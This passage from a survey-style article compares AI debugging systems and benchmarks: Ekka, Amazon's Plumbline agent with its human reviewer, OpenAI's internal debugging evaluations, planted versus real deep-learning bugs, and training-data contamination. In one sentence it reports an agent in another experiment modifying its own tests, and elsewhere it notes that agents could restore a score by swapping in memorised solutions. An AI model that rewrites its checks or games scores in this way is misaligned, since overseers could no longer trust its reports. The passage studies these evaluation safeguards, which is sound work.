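Gu and colleagues also ran Ekka on errors that developers had not yet solved. It diagnosed four, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses. In one case, an image model was producing garbled text in its pictures, and Ekka traced this to a normalization step that ran after each round of image refinement. These cases are good evidence that the method is useful in practice, but they don't give a success rate, because Gu and colleagues collected 20 open errors and do not report how many they tried. One of the four also appears in the 17-error benchmark. A diagnosis cost about $30 on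 average.

Ekka also needs a reproducible error and a correct version of the same program. Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for failures that depend on the timing of parallel processes or on damaged hardware, which are common worries in large training jobs.

### How Amazon traces a failed training job

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of newly released language models. A new model often has no earlier successful run to compare with, so Plumbline tests each part of the job against a separate reference. For example, it compares the loaded weights with the original published file and recalculates one training step with independent code. A coding agent chooses and runs these checks, and tries to trace the cause when a check or a whole job fails.

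Wen and colleagues cite a study of one company's platform, where engineers needed 34.7 hours on average to diagnose an escalated training failure. Guessing at a cause and rerunning the job ties up many machines with each guess. Plumbline's agent instead starts from the failed job's records and narrows the search through five levels: the whole run, the process and phase that failed, the component, the operation, and the line of code. At each level, it picks the least resource-intensive test that could disprove its current explanation.

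Wen and colleagues work through an example with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model. Training had worked on rows of text a few hundred tokens long. With rows of up to 4,914 tokens, the job ran out of memory the first time it tried to calculate gradients. It was using eight nodes, each with eight graphics processors. The search went as follows:

1. The job's records showed that every process handling the last part of the network had requested a single block of hundreds of gigabytes, more than twice its free memory. No log message named the operation responsible. The size of the request pointed to an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of a row.
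2. A small test with long rows reproduced the error on one node in about three minutes. It also failed with other ways of dividing the work, which ruled out communication between the eight nodes as the cause.
3. The code showed that the attention layer looks up selected entries in a large array. When it calculates gradients, it reserves memory for the entire array.
4. A small run on an ordinary processor confirmed this behaviour.

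The code also gave a formula for the memory request. For *b* rows, each with *L* tokens and *n* stored entries, the operation needs space for (*b* × *L*) × (*b* × *n*) × 512 numbers. Processing four rows at once instead of one therefore takes 16 times as much memory. After rounding to the system's block size, the formula exactly matched all 16 requests in the logs. Finding the cause took about half an hour on one node.

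### What the confirming rerun can show

In the last step of the procedure, the agent reruns the failed job with one change and the debugging tools switched off. If the agent changed two things and the job succeeded, it would not know which change mattered. The debugging tools slow the job down, so leaving them on could also affect the result.

A change that makes a rerun succeed may fix only the symptom. Shorter rows, for example, would also have let the DeepSeek job run while leaving the wasteful operation in the code. Here, the exact match between the formula and the 16 logged requests is better evidence of the cause than a successful rerun would be. Wen and colleagues say they confirmed "a fix or workaround" for each problem but don't give the number of each, so some root causes may remain.

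The rerun is also less informative when a failure is silent. Rerunning the DeepSeek job shows whether it still runs out of memory, but a model with a silent bug finishes training even before the bug is fixed, so the rerun has to include the check that exposed the problem. This may be one reason each diagnosis ends by proposing the check that needs the fewest resources to catch the same problem next time.

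### Where people make the decisions

A human reviewer sets the task, approves the agent's plan and decides on critical changes, such as a rerun outside the plan or a fix that would alter what a check tests. If the agent runs out of explanations that a single job could test, the reviewer decides what to do next. After the agent reports a finding, a second agent reconstructs it from the original records, and the reviewer confirms it. The reviewer also decides whether to add the proposed check to the next version of the system.

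Each version of Plumbline fixes in advance the rules for passing a check, so the agent cannot change them. This keeps the agent from modifying its own tests, as an agent did in Padigela and colleagues' experiment.

These safeguards make the findings more reliable, but they make it hard to judge the agent by itself. Wen and colleagues do not report in how many of the 61 cases the reviewer rejected the agent's diagnosis or suggested a better explanation.

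### 61 problems, but no success rate

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline on 13 combinations of five models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, and report that they traced every one. They traced 50 to the code itself. Developers have fixed or received reports of 42 of the problems, including eight that Wen and colleagues were the first to raise.

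Wen and colleagues count one root cause in one framework as one problem. This excludes failures whose cause nobody found, so the result is not a success rate of 100%. They do not report how many searches failed or were abandoned, and they had no comparison group, such as engineers working without the agent. They describe only one search in detail, and it was for a memory error, which stops the job, rather than for a silent bug.

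Plumbline's fixed checks found most of the 32 silent problems. Checks on individual parts of the training process were the first to find 29, and a check on whole training runs found one. The agent noticed the other two while reading the code. For the 29, the failed check narrowed the location before the agent began searching, much as Ekka's measurements did for its language model. Two other tools also find faults without relying on a language model's diagnosis. TrainCheck, by Jiang and colleagues, compares a job with rules learned from good programs, and OpGuard looks for the first operation that differs from a comparable run.

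One of the two problems the agent found by reading was serious. When a framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it swapped the rows and columns of a set of weights in all 32 of the model's expert networks. Because the weight matrices are square, they kept the right shape and no error appeared. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell normally, and the run passed the check for stable training, which does not test the loss value itself. A later check of a single training step confirmed the mistake.

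At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed this check for stable training. In one silent problem, a framework left the end-of-reply token out of the training signal for GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model did not learn when to stop. In another, the optimizer rounded its updates so coarsely that 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same. An agent that watched only the loss, as the agents in BuggyMLE watched the validation score, would have had little reason to investigate either problem.

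### OpenAI's test on its own past problems

OpenAI has a private test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, made up of 20 problems from its own research and engineering. Each one delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve. Some affected the outcome of large training runs. Examples in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) include unexpected drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle coding mistakes.

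The model receives the code and the files from the original runs, including logs and experiment data, and can work with them in an isolated computing environment. It must diagnose the problem and explain the cause. OpenAI scores single attempts, with no credit for later tries. The published description omits the grading criteria and whether a person or another model applies them.

Scores on this test were very low. In OpenAI's GPT-5 card, from August 2025, the best was 2%, by the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. The best score in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card was 8.33%, by GPT-5.2-Codex. The GPT-5.5 card compared three models, and the best was GPT-5.3-Codex at 5.8%. In both later cards, the newer general models did no better than an older model specialized for coding.

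Each of the 20 problems is worth 5% of the score, so a score of 2% must be an average over several rounds of attempts. The best models solved an average of 0.4, 1.7 and 1.2 problems. These differences are too small to show much about which model is better at debugging.

OpenAI dropped the test in June 2026, when it released GPT-5.6. A review had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI did not say how many. If half the problems were unsolvable, the 8.33% score would mean a success rate of one in six on the rest, which is still low.

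This flaw matters because OpenAI uses such tests to decide whether a model could speed up AI research enough to need stronger safeguards. The threshold is the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI concluded, partly from these scores, that GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 do not reach it. An unsolvable problem lowers every model's score and makes models look further from the threshold than they are.

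### The debugging test that remained

OpenAI did not create a direct replacement, but it kept a similar test it had already reported for GPT-5.5. The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. In six of the tasks, the model must rediscover a flawed training environment or undesirable behaviour in an AI model, without being told what to look for. The other additions to the GPT-5.6 tests, such as writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware and speeding up a small language model's training, mostly measure how well a model can build or improve something.

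GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on this evaluation, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the same card, no model exceeded 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The bugs in the debugging evaluation were easier on average, since some took only hours to solve and OpenAI did not report any unsolvable problems among them. The grading may also have been more generous. When OpenAI separately analyzed how performance changes with difficulty, it gave credit for any help that would let a researcher continue, including a partial explanation of the cause, but it is unclear whether the 50.5% also includes partial answers.

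That analysis found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that would have taken a researcher longer, although OpenAI calls its time estimates very rough. OpenAI reports that two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5. They still solved only some of the difficult bugs.

A partial explanation from a model can help a researcher who knows the project. For example, a hint that the problem is probably in the data loader may let the researcher find it within minutes. But an agent working alone would have to find the exact mistake itself, so a score that gives credit for such hints overstates how well the agent would do.

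### How the choice of failures affects the scores

The results come from very different sets of failures and standards of proof:

| | Failures | What counts as a diagnosis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekka | 17 reproducible errors in serving frameworks | The faulty component is one of three named | 80% of single attempts |
| Plumbline | 61 problems in training new models | The reviewer confirms the cause, after a rerun | All 61 traced, failed searches not reported |
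| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 20 problems that each delayed a major project | An explanation of the cause, with unpublished criteria | 8.33% at best |
| OpenAI's debugging evaluation | 41 bugs from research experiments | Not fully described | 50.5% for GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI chose the 20 problems because they were hard for its own teams. Gu and colleagues needed errors they could reproduce on their own machines, and Wen and colleagues included only problems whose cause they had found. If someone ran Ekka's 17 errors through OpenAI's grading, or OpenAI's 20 problems through Plumbline, the order of the results could easily change.

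All of these failures have a known cause, because a model's diagnosis has to be checked against one. Companies presumably also have failures that nobody explained, or that went away after an unrelated update. Models haven't been tested on those, apart from the open errors on which Gu and colleagues tried Ekka. The recorded causes may also be incomplete, as some Stack Overflow answers were. But the engineers here usually had to get a large system working again, which is a stronger check than having an answer accepted on a forum.

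These tests include failures largely missing from the earlier ones, such as faults in low-level kernels, in how a job divides work between processors, and in the conversion of saved weights. Of Plumbline's 61 problems, 27 were in the training framework's dependencies, so a benchmark that plants bugs in a project's own files would not contain them.

The sets are small, though. Ekka's 15 successes out of 17 give a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 99%. Outsiders also can't inspect the problems or the grading in the private tests. Keeping the tests private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training, but it also meant that only OpenAI could discover that some of its problems were unsolvable, which it did after publishing scores for most of a year. Ekka's code is public, so other researchers can check its results.

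Unlike BuggyMLE and SilentTrain Bench, OpenAI's tests include a record of how people did on the same bugs. Researchers solved all of them, though some took days. However, the researchers could run new experiments and ask colleagues who knew the system, while the models had only the files and tools OpenAI gave them.

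## Whether planted bugs resemble the bugs developers make

GPT-4 named every planted fault in Kim and colleagues' experiment but only 62% of the real ones, which suggests that planted bugs make models look better than they are. This matters for BuggyMLE because all its bugs are planted. But planting can also make a bug harder to find than a developer's own mistake. In experiments on ordinary software, planted bugs were usually easier, though the difference varied widely and sometimes disappeared. No published experiment seems to compare planted and real deep learning bugs on equal terms.

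### How planting can make a test too easy

Many tools that plant bugs make one local change, as DeepCrime does when it alters a single setting of a working program. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) reports that 38% of the real faults it reviewed combine several mistakes. When a program has only one fault, the right change restores the score and confirms the diagnosis. When there are several, correcting the learning rate may have no visible effect until someone also corrects the loss function, and a developer may undo a good repair because it didn't seem to help.

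*Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) makes a similar point about ordinary code, where tools that change only a few places produce bugs that are easy to detect and repair. Making more changes does not fully solve the problem, because a model trained to predict bugs may pick out heavily altered code by its unusual appearance.

A planted bug is also easier to find and fix because the rest of the program works well. The one bad value may stand out, and a good version is only one change away, whereas a program from a forum may have poor choices throughout. Kim and colleagues found alternative fixes for both planted and real faults. These differed from the recorded fix in 2.17 settings on average for planted faults and 6.32 for real ones. The researchers think this is because each planted fault changes only one setting.

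A debugger in such a test can also assume that the program has a fault, which a developer whose model has disappointing accuracy can't do, because the task may simply be hard. Tests on collected bugs, including Cao and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, often have the same weakness. It is easy to avoid with planted bugs, because the clean program is available to include in the test.

Some planted bugs look unnatural. In *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), people rated the realism of bugs that language models had introduced into ordinary software. They rated bugs much lower when a model had been told to insert one than when it had made a mistake while trying to rewrite a working function or add a feature. But *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. In BuggyMLE, agents fixed the most realistic bugs least often.

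Researchers also tend to keep planted bugs that have a clear effect, as BuggyMLE's checks require. Wu and colleagues select projects that run quickly and have a stable score that responds to changes in the code. For programs that predict a number, Kim and colleagues kept planted faults that raised the loss to between 1.5 and 5 times the original. The bug in BLOOM-176B, which left loss and accuracy looking normal, would probably have failed both filters.

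### How planting can make a test too hard

The hardest BuggyMLE projects have 23 to 60 bugs each. The 305 real faults that Jahangirova and colleagues analysed involved an average of 1.8 separate mistakes, and none involved more than 13. Even ten bugs is a lot by comparison, although the programs in that analysis are usually much shorter than a BuggyMLE project. With so many bugs, an agent may fix one correctly and see no improvement because a worse one still keeps the score low.

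BuggyMLE's injector also wrote comments justifying many of its changes. Developers write misleading comments too, but usually by accident. A developer's comment often describes what the code should do, so a mismatch between the comment and the code can reveal the bug. A comment written to justify a planted bug removes that clue.

Tests with planted bugs usually provide one version of a project, with no record of earlier changes. An agent in BuggyMLE can't review recent changes or ask the colleague who wrote the data loader, as a developer could when a model gets worse. Tests based on forum posts also lack these aids, and real projects may not have a useful history either. Jahangirova and colleagues note that developers often upload deep learning code only after the model works, so the repository doesn't show the failed versions.

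Planted bugs can be difficult. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) created 12,629 buggy Python programs with a language model that wrote each bug as a set of line changes. They report that these bugs are more challenging than those in existing benchmarks. The programs also differ from those in the existing benchmarks, so the result does not show that planting made the bugs harder.

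### How real the collected bugs are

A comparison also needs real bugs, and many in published collections differ from what the developer posted. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five collections, including DeepFD and defect4ML, and excluded 185 for reasons such as dead links, missing code and questions that did not describe a bug. In seven of defect4ML's 100 entries, the "buggy" and fixed programs were identical or differed only in variable names and print statements.

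Two of the researchers independently compared the remaining 305 faults with the original posts or code changes. They considered a fault realistic if it met four conditions:

1. The buggy code matches the source (52.8% of faults did).
2. The fix matches the one in the source (72.8%).
3. The training data are those mentioned in the source (71.8%).
4. The training data are realistic, so random numbers do not qualify (42.6%).

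Only 47 faults, or 15.4%, met all four. The results varied widely between collections:

| Collection | Faults analysed | Code and fix both match | All four conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| defect4ML | 68 | 48 | 29 (43%) |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 13 | 11 (29%) |
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 4 (19%) |
| DeepFD | 36 | 6 | 2 (6%) |
| SFData | 142 | 44 | 1 (1%) |

SFData lowers the overall figure. It contains only faults caused by incompatible array shapes, which people often report with made-up data because the values don't matter. Without SFData, 46 of 163 faults (28%) met all four conditions.

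Some of the differences add new faults. In several DeepFD programs, the collection's creators removed 20% of the training data from the buggy version and restored it in the fixed one. The developer never made that mistake, so it is effectively a planted fault in a program listed as real. Jahangirova and colleagues say that bugs reconstructed this loosely are not very different from bugs planted by hand.

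Two of their examples are also among the nine real programs in Kim and colleagues' test of GPT-4. In one, D9, a developer's program classified handwritten digits with only 10% accuracy. According to the accepted Stack Overflow answer, the program rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, and correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The DeepFD fix also changes the batch size and two activation functions, including one from softmax to sigmoid, which is unsuitable for choosing among ten digits. Kim and colleagues' answer key for D9 lists preprocessing, activation function and batch size as faults, so a model that found only the developer's actual mistake would have a recall of one third.

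The other example is D1, whose developer wanted to classify handwritten digits. The posted code instead trains the network on rows of 128 ones and rows of 128 zeros, and DeepFD copies this faithfully. Although a developer did post this program, telling rows of ones from rows of zeros is not a very realistic task.

Only two faults in the DeepFD collection met all four conditions, so at least seven of Kim and colleagues' nine real programs failed at least one of them. The same five researchers wrote both studies, and Kim and colleagues had already checked the programs against the original posts. GPT-4's recall of 0.62 therefore partly measures how well it agrees with unreliable answer keys.

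Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the realistic faults, running each buggy and fixed program 20 times. For faults that affected performance, the worst run of the fixed program had to do at least as well as the best run of the buggy one. They also included 43 shape faults that failed only the conditions on training data, bringing the total to 90. They reproduced 49 faults (54%), including 29 shape faults, and 46 of the 49 behaved consistently. They reproduced only 20 of the 46 faults that were not shape faults, and 17 of those 20 were consistent. These figures come from a version of the study dated October 2026. An earlier account of the same review gave 58 realistic faults and 18 stable ones.

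In nine defect4ML cases, the fix made no statistically significant difference. Some of these may be real mistakes with small effects, so checking collected bugs for reproducibility can favour bugs with clear effects, as planting does. The four conditions are also strict. A program with altered training data may still be a good debugging exercise, but a model's score on it is weaker evidence of how well the model handles the bugs that developers make.

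### Planted and real bugs in ordinary software

One of the clearest comparisons involves variable misuse, a bug in which a function uses the wrong variable, such as `width` instead of `height`. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a classifier built on CuBERT, a language model for code, to spot such bugs. The training data contained equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly planted bug.

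The classifier was nearly perfect on a test set whose bugs were planted the same way as those in its training data. When the researchers replaced the planted bugs with real ones of the same type from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. The drop suggests that randomly planted misuses differ from those programmers make.

The researchers then added a large amount of correct code, as in a real repository, and precision fell to 3%. This happened because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false reports when bugs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 40% of bugs and wrongly flags 5% of correct functions. If half the functions are buggy, 89% of its reports are right. On the researchers' main test set, which has 336 variable misuses and 61,539 correct functions, only about 4% of its reports would be right.

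This experiment separates the effect of unnatural bugs from that of too many bugs. But the classifier had learned from planted bugs, so it had an advantage on them that GPT-4 or Claude might not have. The closest parallel in deep learning is the Qwen model that Wu and colleagues trained on planted bugs.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested general language models on code that describes computer chips. Twelve models each reviewed two buggy versions of 42 designs. In one version, a tool had planted a bug by making a small change to bug-free code, such as swapping an operator. The other had a natural bug, which a language model had made while writing the design. The models missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in nine of 504 (1.8%). The difference is statistically significant, and ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than planted ones.

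The models were about three times as likely to miss the natural bugs as the planted ones, but they still caught more than 94% of the natural bugs. They rejected correct designs about as often in both conditions (22% and 21%). The natural bugs came from language models rather than engineers, so the result may not apply to human mistakes. Before the researchers corrected errors in the simulations used to determine which designs were faulty, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator. Such errors alone can therefore create a large gap in detection rates.

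### Bugs that agents make on purpose and by accident

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of bug using the same coding agent software. R2E-Gym undoes changes that people made to public projects. SWE-smith plants bugs by applying rules, having a model rewrite functions, or reversing earlier changes. For the other two kinds, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 either followed an instruction to add a bug or tried to add a feature and broke something by accident. The table shows the share of bugs that three models fixed and the average size, in tokens, of the changes that introduced the bugs.

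| Origin of the bugs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undone human changes (R2E-Gym) | 68.7% | 63.5% | 32.8% | 353 |
| Planted by several methods (SWE-smith) | 77.5% | 65.9% | 29.4% | 598 |
| Planted by an agent on purpose | 67.8% | 54.6% | 13.4% | 435 |
| Made by an agent by accident | 53.4% | 41.4% | 18.5% | 4,376 |

GPT-5 fixed a larger share of the planted bugs in SWE-smith than of the bugs made by people, but Claude fixed nearly equal shares of both, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on SWE-smith. Claude also fixed 70.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues, which is a larger share than it fixed in SWE-smith. Whether planted bugs look easier therefore depends on both the model and the set of real bugs.

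Bugs that an agent planted on purpose were about as hard for GPT-5 as human bugs, and harder for Claude and GPT-4o. GPT-5 and Claude had the most trouble with bugs the agent introduced by accident. GPT-4o fixed more of the accidental bugs than the deliberate ones, although Sonwane and colleagues describe the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models. The changes that introduced accidental bugs were about ten times as large as those that introduced deliberate ones, and covered an average of 4.2 files instead of 1.3. The agent's intention may therefore matter less than the amount of code it changed.

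The mix of bug types also differed. Faulty logic and conditions were especially common in SWE-smith, while many of the bugs that agents planted deliberately involved inconsistent stored values or unintended changes to shared data. The bugs that agents introduced by accident had a more even mix, similar to that of human bugs.

### What carries over to deep learning

When bugs are rare, a larger share of a model's alarms are false. This is true of any kind of software, so it should apply to deep learning too. A model that raises a false alarm about one in five working training scripts would waste a lot of time at a company where most scripts work. The exact gaps between planted and real bugs in other software are less likely to hold for deep learning.

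Sonwane and colleagues required every planted bug to make an existing test fail, and they gave the agent a description of the problem. Silent deep learning bugs usually have no failing test. Whether a learning rate of 0.1 is a mistake can also depend on the network, whereas a wrong variable is a mistake whatever data the program receives. Planting such a learning rate can produce a mistake that a developer could easily have made.

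Jahangirova and colleagues found that DeepCrime could have produced 20% of the real faults, if someone used it repeatedly for faults with several mistakes. However, DeepCrime does not cover shape faults or the code in TFBugs2018. In the other three collections, it could have produced 43% of the faults and 61% of the individual mistakes. For this kind of bug, the individual planted mistakes are often realistic. Planted bugs differ from real ones more in how many mistakes occur together and in what the rest of the program is like.

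Three of the older localization tools that Humbatova and colleagues compared also had much lower recall on real faults than on planted ones. These tools apply fixed rules, so how natural the code looks could not have helped them find the planted faults. The types of fault and the programs themselves probably account for much of the drop.

The surrounding program can also make planted faults harder to repair. Jahangirova and colleagues note that in an earlier study by Kim's team, repair tools did better on the real faults than on the planted ones. They attribute this to the planted faults being in more complex models with larger datasets. A bug's origin and the size of its program can therefore affect scores in opposite directions, and a comparison that changes both cannot separate their effects.

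### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would start with a real bug in a project whose history is available, along with a fix that reliably restores the score. The researchers would then plant a bug of the same type in the fixed version, with the same number of mistakes, a similar number of changed lines and a similar effect on the score. For example, if the developer had created the optimizer before changing the model, the planted bug might also make the optimizer update the wrong weights, but through a different line.

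The same model would then attempt both versions with the same information, tools and time limit. It would also review the fixed version, to measure false alarms. A grader who did not know which bug was planted would check whether each repair removed the root cause. The existing comparisons meet only some of these requirements:

| Comparison | Same model and grading | Same type of bug | Same number of bugs | Similar code size |
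|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on deep learning programs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Classifier for variable misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Reviewers of chip designs | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Coding agents on four kinds of bug | Yes | No | Unclear | No |

Only the first comparison involves deep learning, and its real and planted programs are the most poorly matched. Just two of its nine real programs, D1 and D7, have a single fault, as the planted ones do. Two of the planted programs have the same fault as D7, a wrong learning rate. GPT-4 always found it in those two but usually missed it in D7. However, D7 predicts a number and the other two are standard classifiers, so the difference could be due to the type of program rather than to whether the bug was planted.

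A proper test would also need many more bugs. Suppose a model finds 80% of planted bugs and 65% of real ones. With one attempt at each bug and no pairing, researchers would need about 140 bugs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Pairing each planted bug with a real one could reduce that number, but Jahangirova and colleagues had only 46 stable faults, 29 of which were shape errors. To find more, they suggest recording developers while they build models, which would capture mistakes that never reach a forum or repository. They expect such studies to be very expensive.

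## Whether models have already seen the bugs and their fixes

Language models learn from public text and code, which may include the bugs, fixes or original programs later used to test them. Researchers call this contamination. It can inflate scores, because a model that has memorized the right code can reproduce it without working out what is wrong. The tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and BuggyMLE's agents all used material that was public before the models were trained, and none of the three studies measured how much this affected the scores.

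### What a model could remember

Exposure is most direct when a model's training data includes both a bug and its published fix. The XOR program in Cao and colleagues' test comes from a Stack Overflow question, and the fix comes from the replies. A model that had memorized the page could reproduce the fix when given the code, without diagnosing why the network fails.

When someone plants a bug in a well-known program, the model may remember the original. Small networks that classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs appear in many tutorials, often with similar layers and settings. A model can compare the buggy program with the version it remembers and undo any differences. It could correct a wrong learning rate this way without knowing what that value does to training.

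A model's training data may also include public discussion of the same task. Kaggle competitors publish their code and explain what worked, so an agent may replace the buggy network with a strong solution it memorized from the cactus competition. The score then recovers, but the bug either remains elsewhere in the project or is removed only because the code around it was replaced.

This kind of memory is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. Engineers also learn from tutorials and forum answers, and a model that has learned that cross-entropy suits classification can apply that to any classifier. Exposure distorts a test when the model does better on the test's own bugs than it would on similar bugs in an unpublished program.

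### The bugs are older than the models

Cao and colleagues say ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. Their 34 Stack Overflow posts date from between mid-2015 and late 2019, judging by their post numbers, which Stack Overflow assigns in order. The nine real programs in the GPT-4 experiment all come from these posts. OpenAI says most of the original GPT-4's training data also ended in September 2021.

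| Test | Source of the material | When it became public | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on real bugs | Stack Overflow | 2015–2019 | Training data to September 2021 |
| GPT-4 on real bugs | Stack Overflow | 2015–2019 | Training data mostly to September 2021 |
| GPT-4 on planted bugs | DeepCrime's public package | 2020 | Same as above |
| BuggyMLE | Kaggle competitions | 2013–2022, from the years in seven of the 22 names | Released from October 2025 to October 2026 |

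The forum bugs could also have entered the training data through the DeepFD collection, which pairs each buggy program with a repaired version. Kim and colleagues date its public code repository to 2021, so a later model could have learned the fixes from it even if it had never seen the original posts.

These dates show only that models could have been trained on the bugs and their fixes. Companies filter their training data, and a model doesn't memorize everything that remains. It may retain little of a page that appears once, while a popular tutorial may appear in hundreds of slightly different copies.

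### ChatGPT's weak results do not rule out memory

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's training data may have included their programs. They argue that ChatGPT had not memorized the programs, because it did not perform well with various prompts, and say this partly eases the concern.

The argument is weak because a model may reproduce memorized material only when the prompt contains the right cue. The enhanced prompt, which led to many more repairs, included facts from the original question. Those facts provide useful information about the program, but they could also trigger recall of the page containing the question.

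For one program, ChatGPT reported no bug in any of its five runs with the basic prompt, but found and repaired all three listed faults every time with the enhanced prompt. Knowing the program's purpose may have helped it diagnose the faults, or it may have recognized the question from its training data. Testing it on a similar but unpublished program, with the same kind of description, would help distinguish between these explanations.

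### GPT-4 and the programs behind the planted faults

Kim and colleagues also mention the risk of exposure and say they partly addressed it by including planted faults, which they describe as guaranteed to be absent from the training data. This claim is too strong, since they took the faults from DeepCrime's public package. The package contains saved, trained versions of the altered programs, which are less likely than ordinary code to be in a language model's training data. The faults may well have been new to GPT-4, but the guarantee does not cover the original programs, before the faults were planted.

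GPT-4's scores are some evidence that it wasn't simply recalling published fixes. It did better on the planted faults than on the real ones, even though the fixes for the real ones were public. If recalling those fixes had helped much, the gap should have been smaller or reversed. But GPT-4 may have remembered the programs as they were before the faults were planted, which would also produce this pattern.

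D9, the digit classifier, has a recorded fix that differs from the accepted forum answer. A model that had memorized the recorded fix should name all three faults it corrects, but GPT-4 named 40% of them on average. So GPT-4 probably wasn't repeating a memorized fix for D9, though this is only one program.

The repairs don't look like exact copies of the original programs either, because most of them apparently did not reverse the planted change, as an exact copy would. The models could have learned suitable settings from many similar examples without memorizing the specific program.

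### What BuggyMLE rules out

Wu and colleagues checked only that the test projects did not overlap with the data they used to train their own Qwen model. They did not check the data on which the Claude, Gemini and original Qwen models had already been trained.

Wu and colleagues built the clean projects and planted the bugs themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen the fixes or the exact originals. But the competitions had been public for years. The latest date in their names is May 2022, more than three years before the release of the oldest Claude model in the test.

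In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs for the same 22 competitions without a project to repair. The table compares these programs with its repairs by average percentile on the competition leaderboards, where higher is better. The clean projects averaged 49.1.

| Task given to Claude Sonnet 5 | Average percentile |
|---|---|
| Write a program from the competition description, without tools | 61.2 |
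| Write a program in one file, with tools | 73.9 |
| Repair a project with one bug | 39.2 |
| Repair a project with ten bugs | 12.6 |

Sonnet 5 was given only the description and wrote programs that ranked higher on average than the clean projects. An agent with this ability could restore a project's score by replacing its code instead of finding the bugs. The experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5 remembered published solutions or is good at this kind of work. A fair test would use a new competition with no public discussion.

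Sonnet 5 did not fully use this ability when repairing projects. Its repairs of ten-bug projects ranked far below the programs it wrote from scratch, so it was not replacing every buggy project with a strong solution. Opus 5.5 may have behaved differently, since its repairs of such projects often outranked the clean originals.

Knowing about a competition is more likely to inflate score recovery than full repair, but it could also help with full repair. For example, someone who has read that a competition scores predictions by their order is more likely to notice a line that rounds them to 0 or 1.

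### Asking for code the model has not been given

The simplest way to look for memorized code is to give a model the beginning of a file and ask for the rest. A long, exact match suggests that the model was trained on the file, especially if the match includes an unusual comment or variable name. This works poorly for standard deep learning code, because a model can predict the next line of a common Keras example without having been trained on that copy. The test therefore needs a comparison with new programs of the same kind. Failure to reproduce the file is also only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since the model may have learned the fix but not the exact text.

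Researchers can also calculate how predictable the original code is to the model. They feed it the code one token at a time and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the usual measure is:

average negative log-likelihood = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

The result is 0.11 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gives every token a probability of 0.5. A low value can mean that the code is familiar, but simple code also gets one. Comparing the original code with a rewritten version that does the same thing reduces this problem. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for text supplied by the user.

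Ramos, Mamede and colleagues used both approaches in their 2024 paper *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*. CodeGen-Multi, an older open model, showed strong signs of memorizing Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs in Java programs. Llama 3.1, a newer model trained on much more data, showed only limited signs. A test can therefore be much more contaminated for one model than for another, and a model's age or the size of its training data is not enough to tell how contaminated the test is.

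Another method is to give a model only the description of a bug, without the code or a list of files, and ask which file is at fault. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam did this with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, all from public Python projects. The best model named the right file 76% of the time. On issues from projects outside SWE-bench, the best result was 53%.

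The same researchers asked models to write the corrected function from the issue and the surrounding file, and measured the share of five-token sequences that matched the developers' version. The highest share was 35% on SWE-bench and 18% on other benchmarks. Both this gap and the 23-point gap in naming files suggest memorization, but the projects also differ. A model may know a popular project's layout and coding style well without having seen a particular bug, so the gap in naming files doesn't measure how much contamination raised repair scores.

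The method can also produce reassuring results. In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. They took 66 reports that did not name the faulty file or function and asked for a diagnosis without access to the code. The answers covered 21.1% of the faulty functions. Coverage was 17.1% when they added the public issue number, which might have helped a model recall the bug, and 46.7% when they gave access to the code.

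So most of the success in that experiment depended on reading the code. But 21.1% is nearly half of 46.7%, and the researchers cannot say how much of it came from general knowledge of the software, good guesses or memory. A model might also remember a bug from its description rather than its number, and the researchers do not rule out exposure during training.

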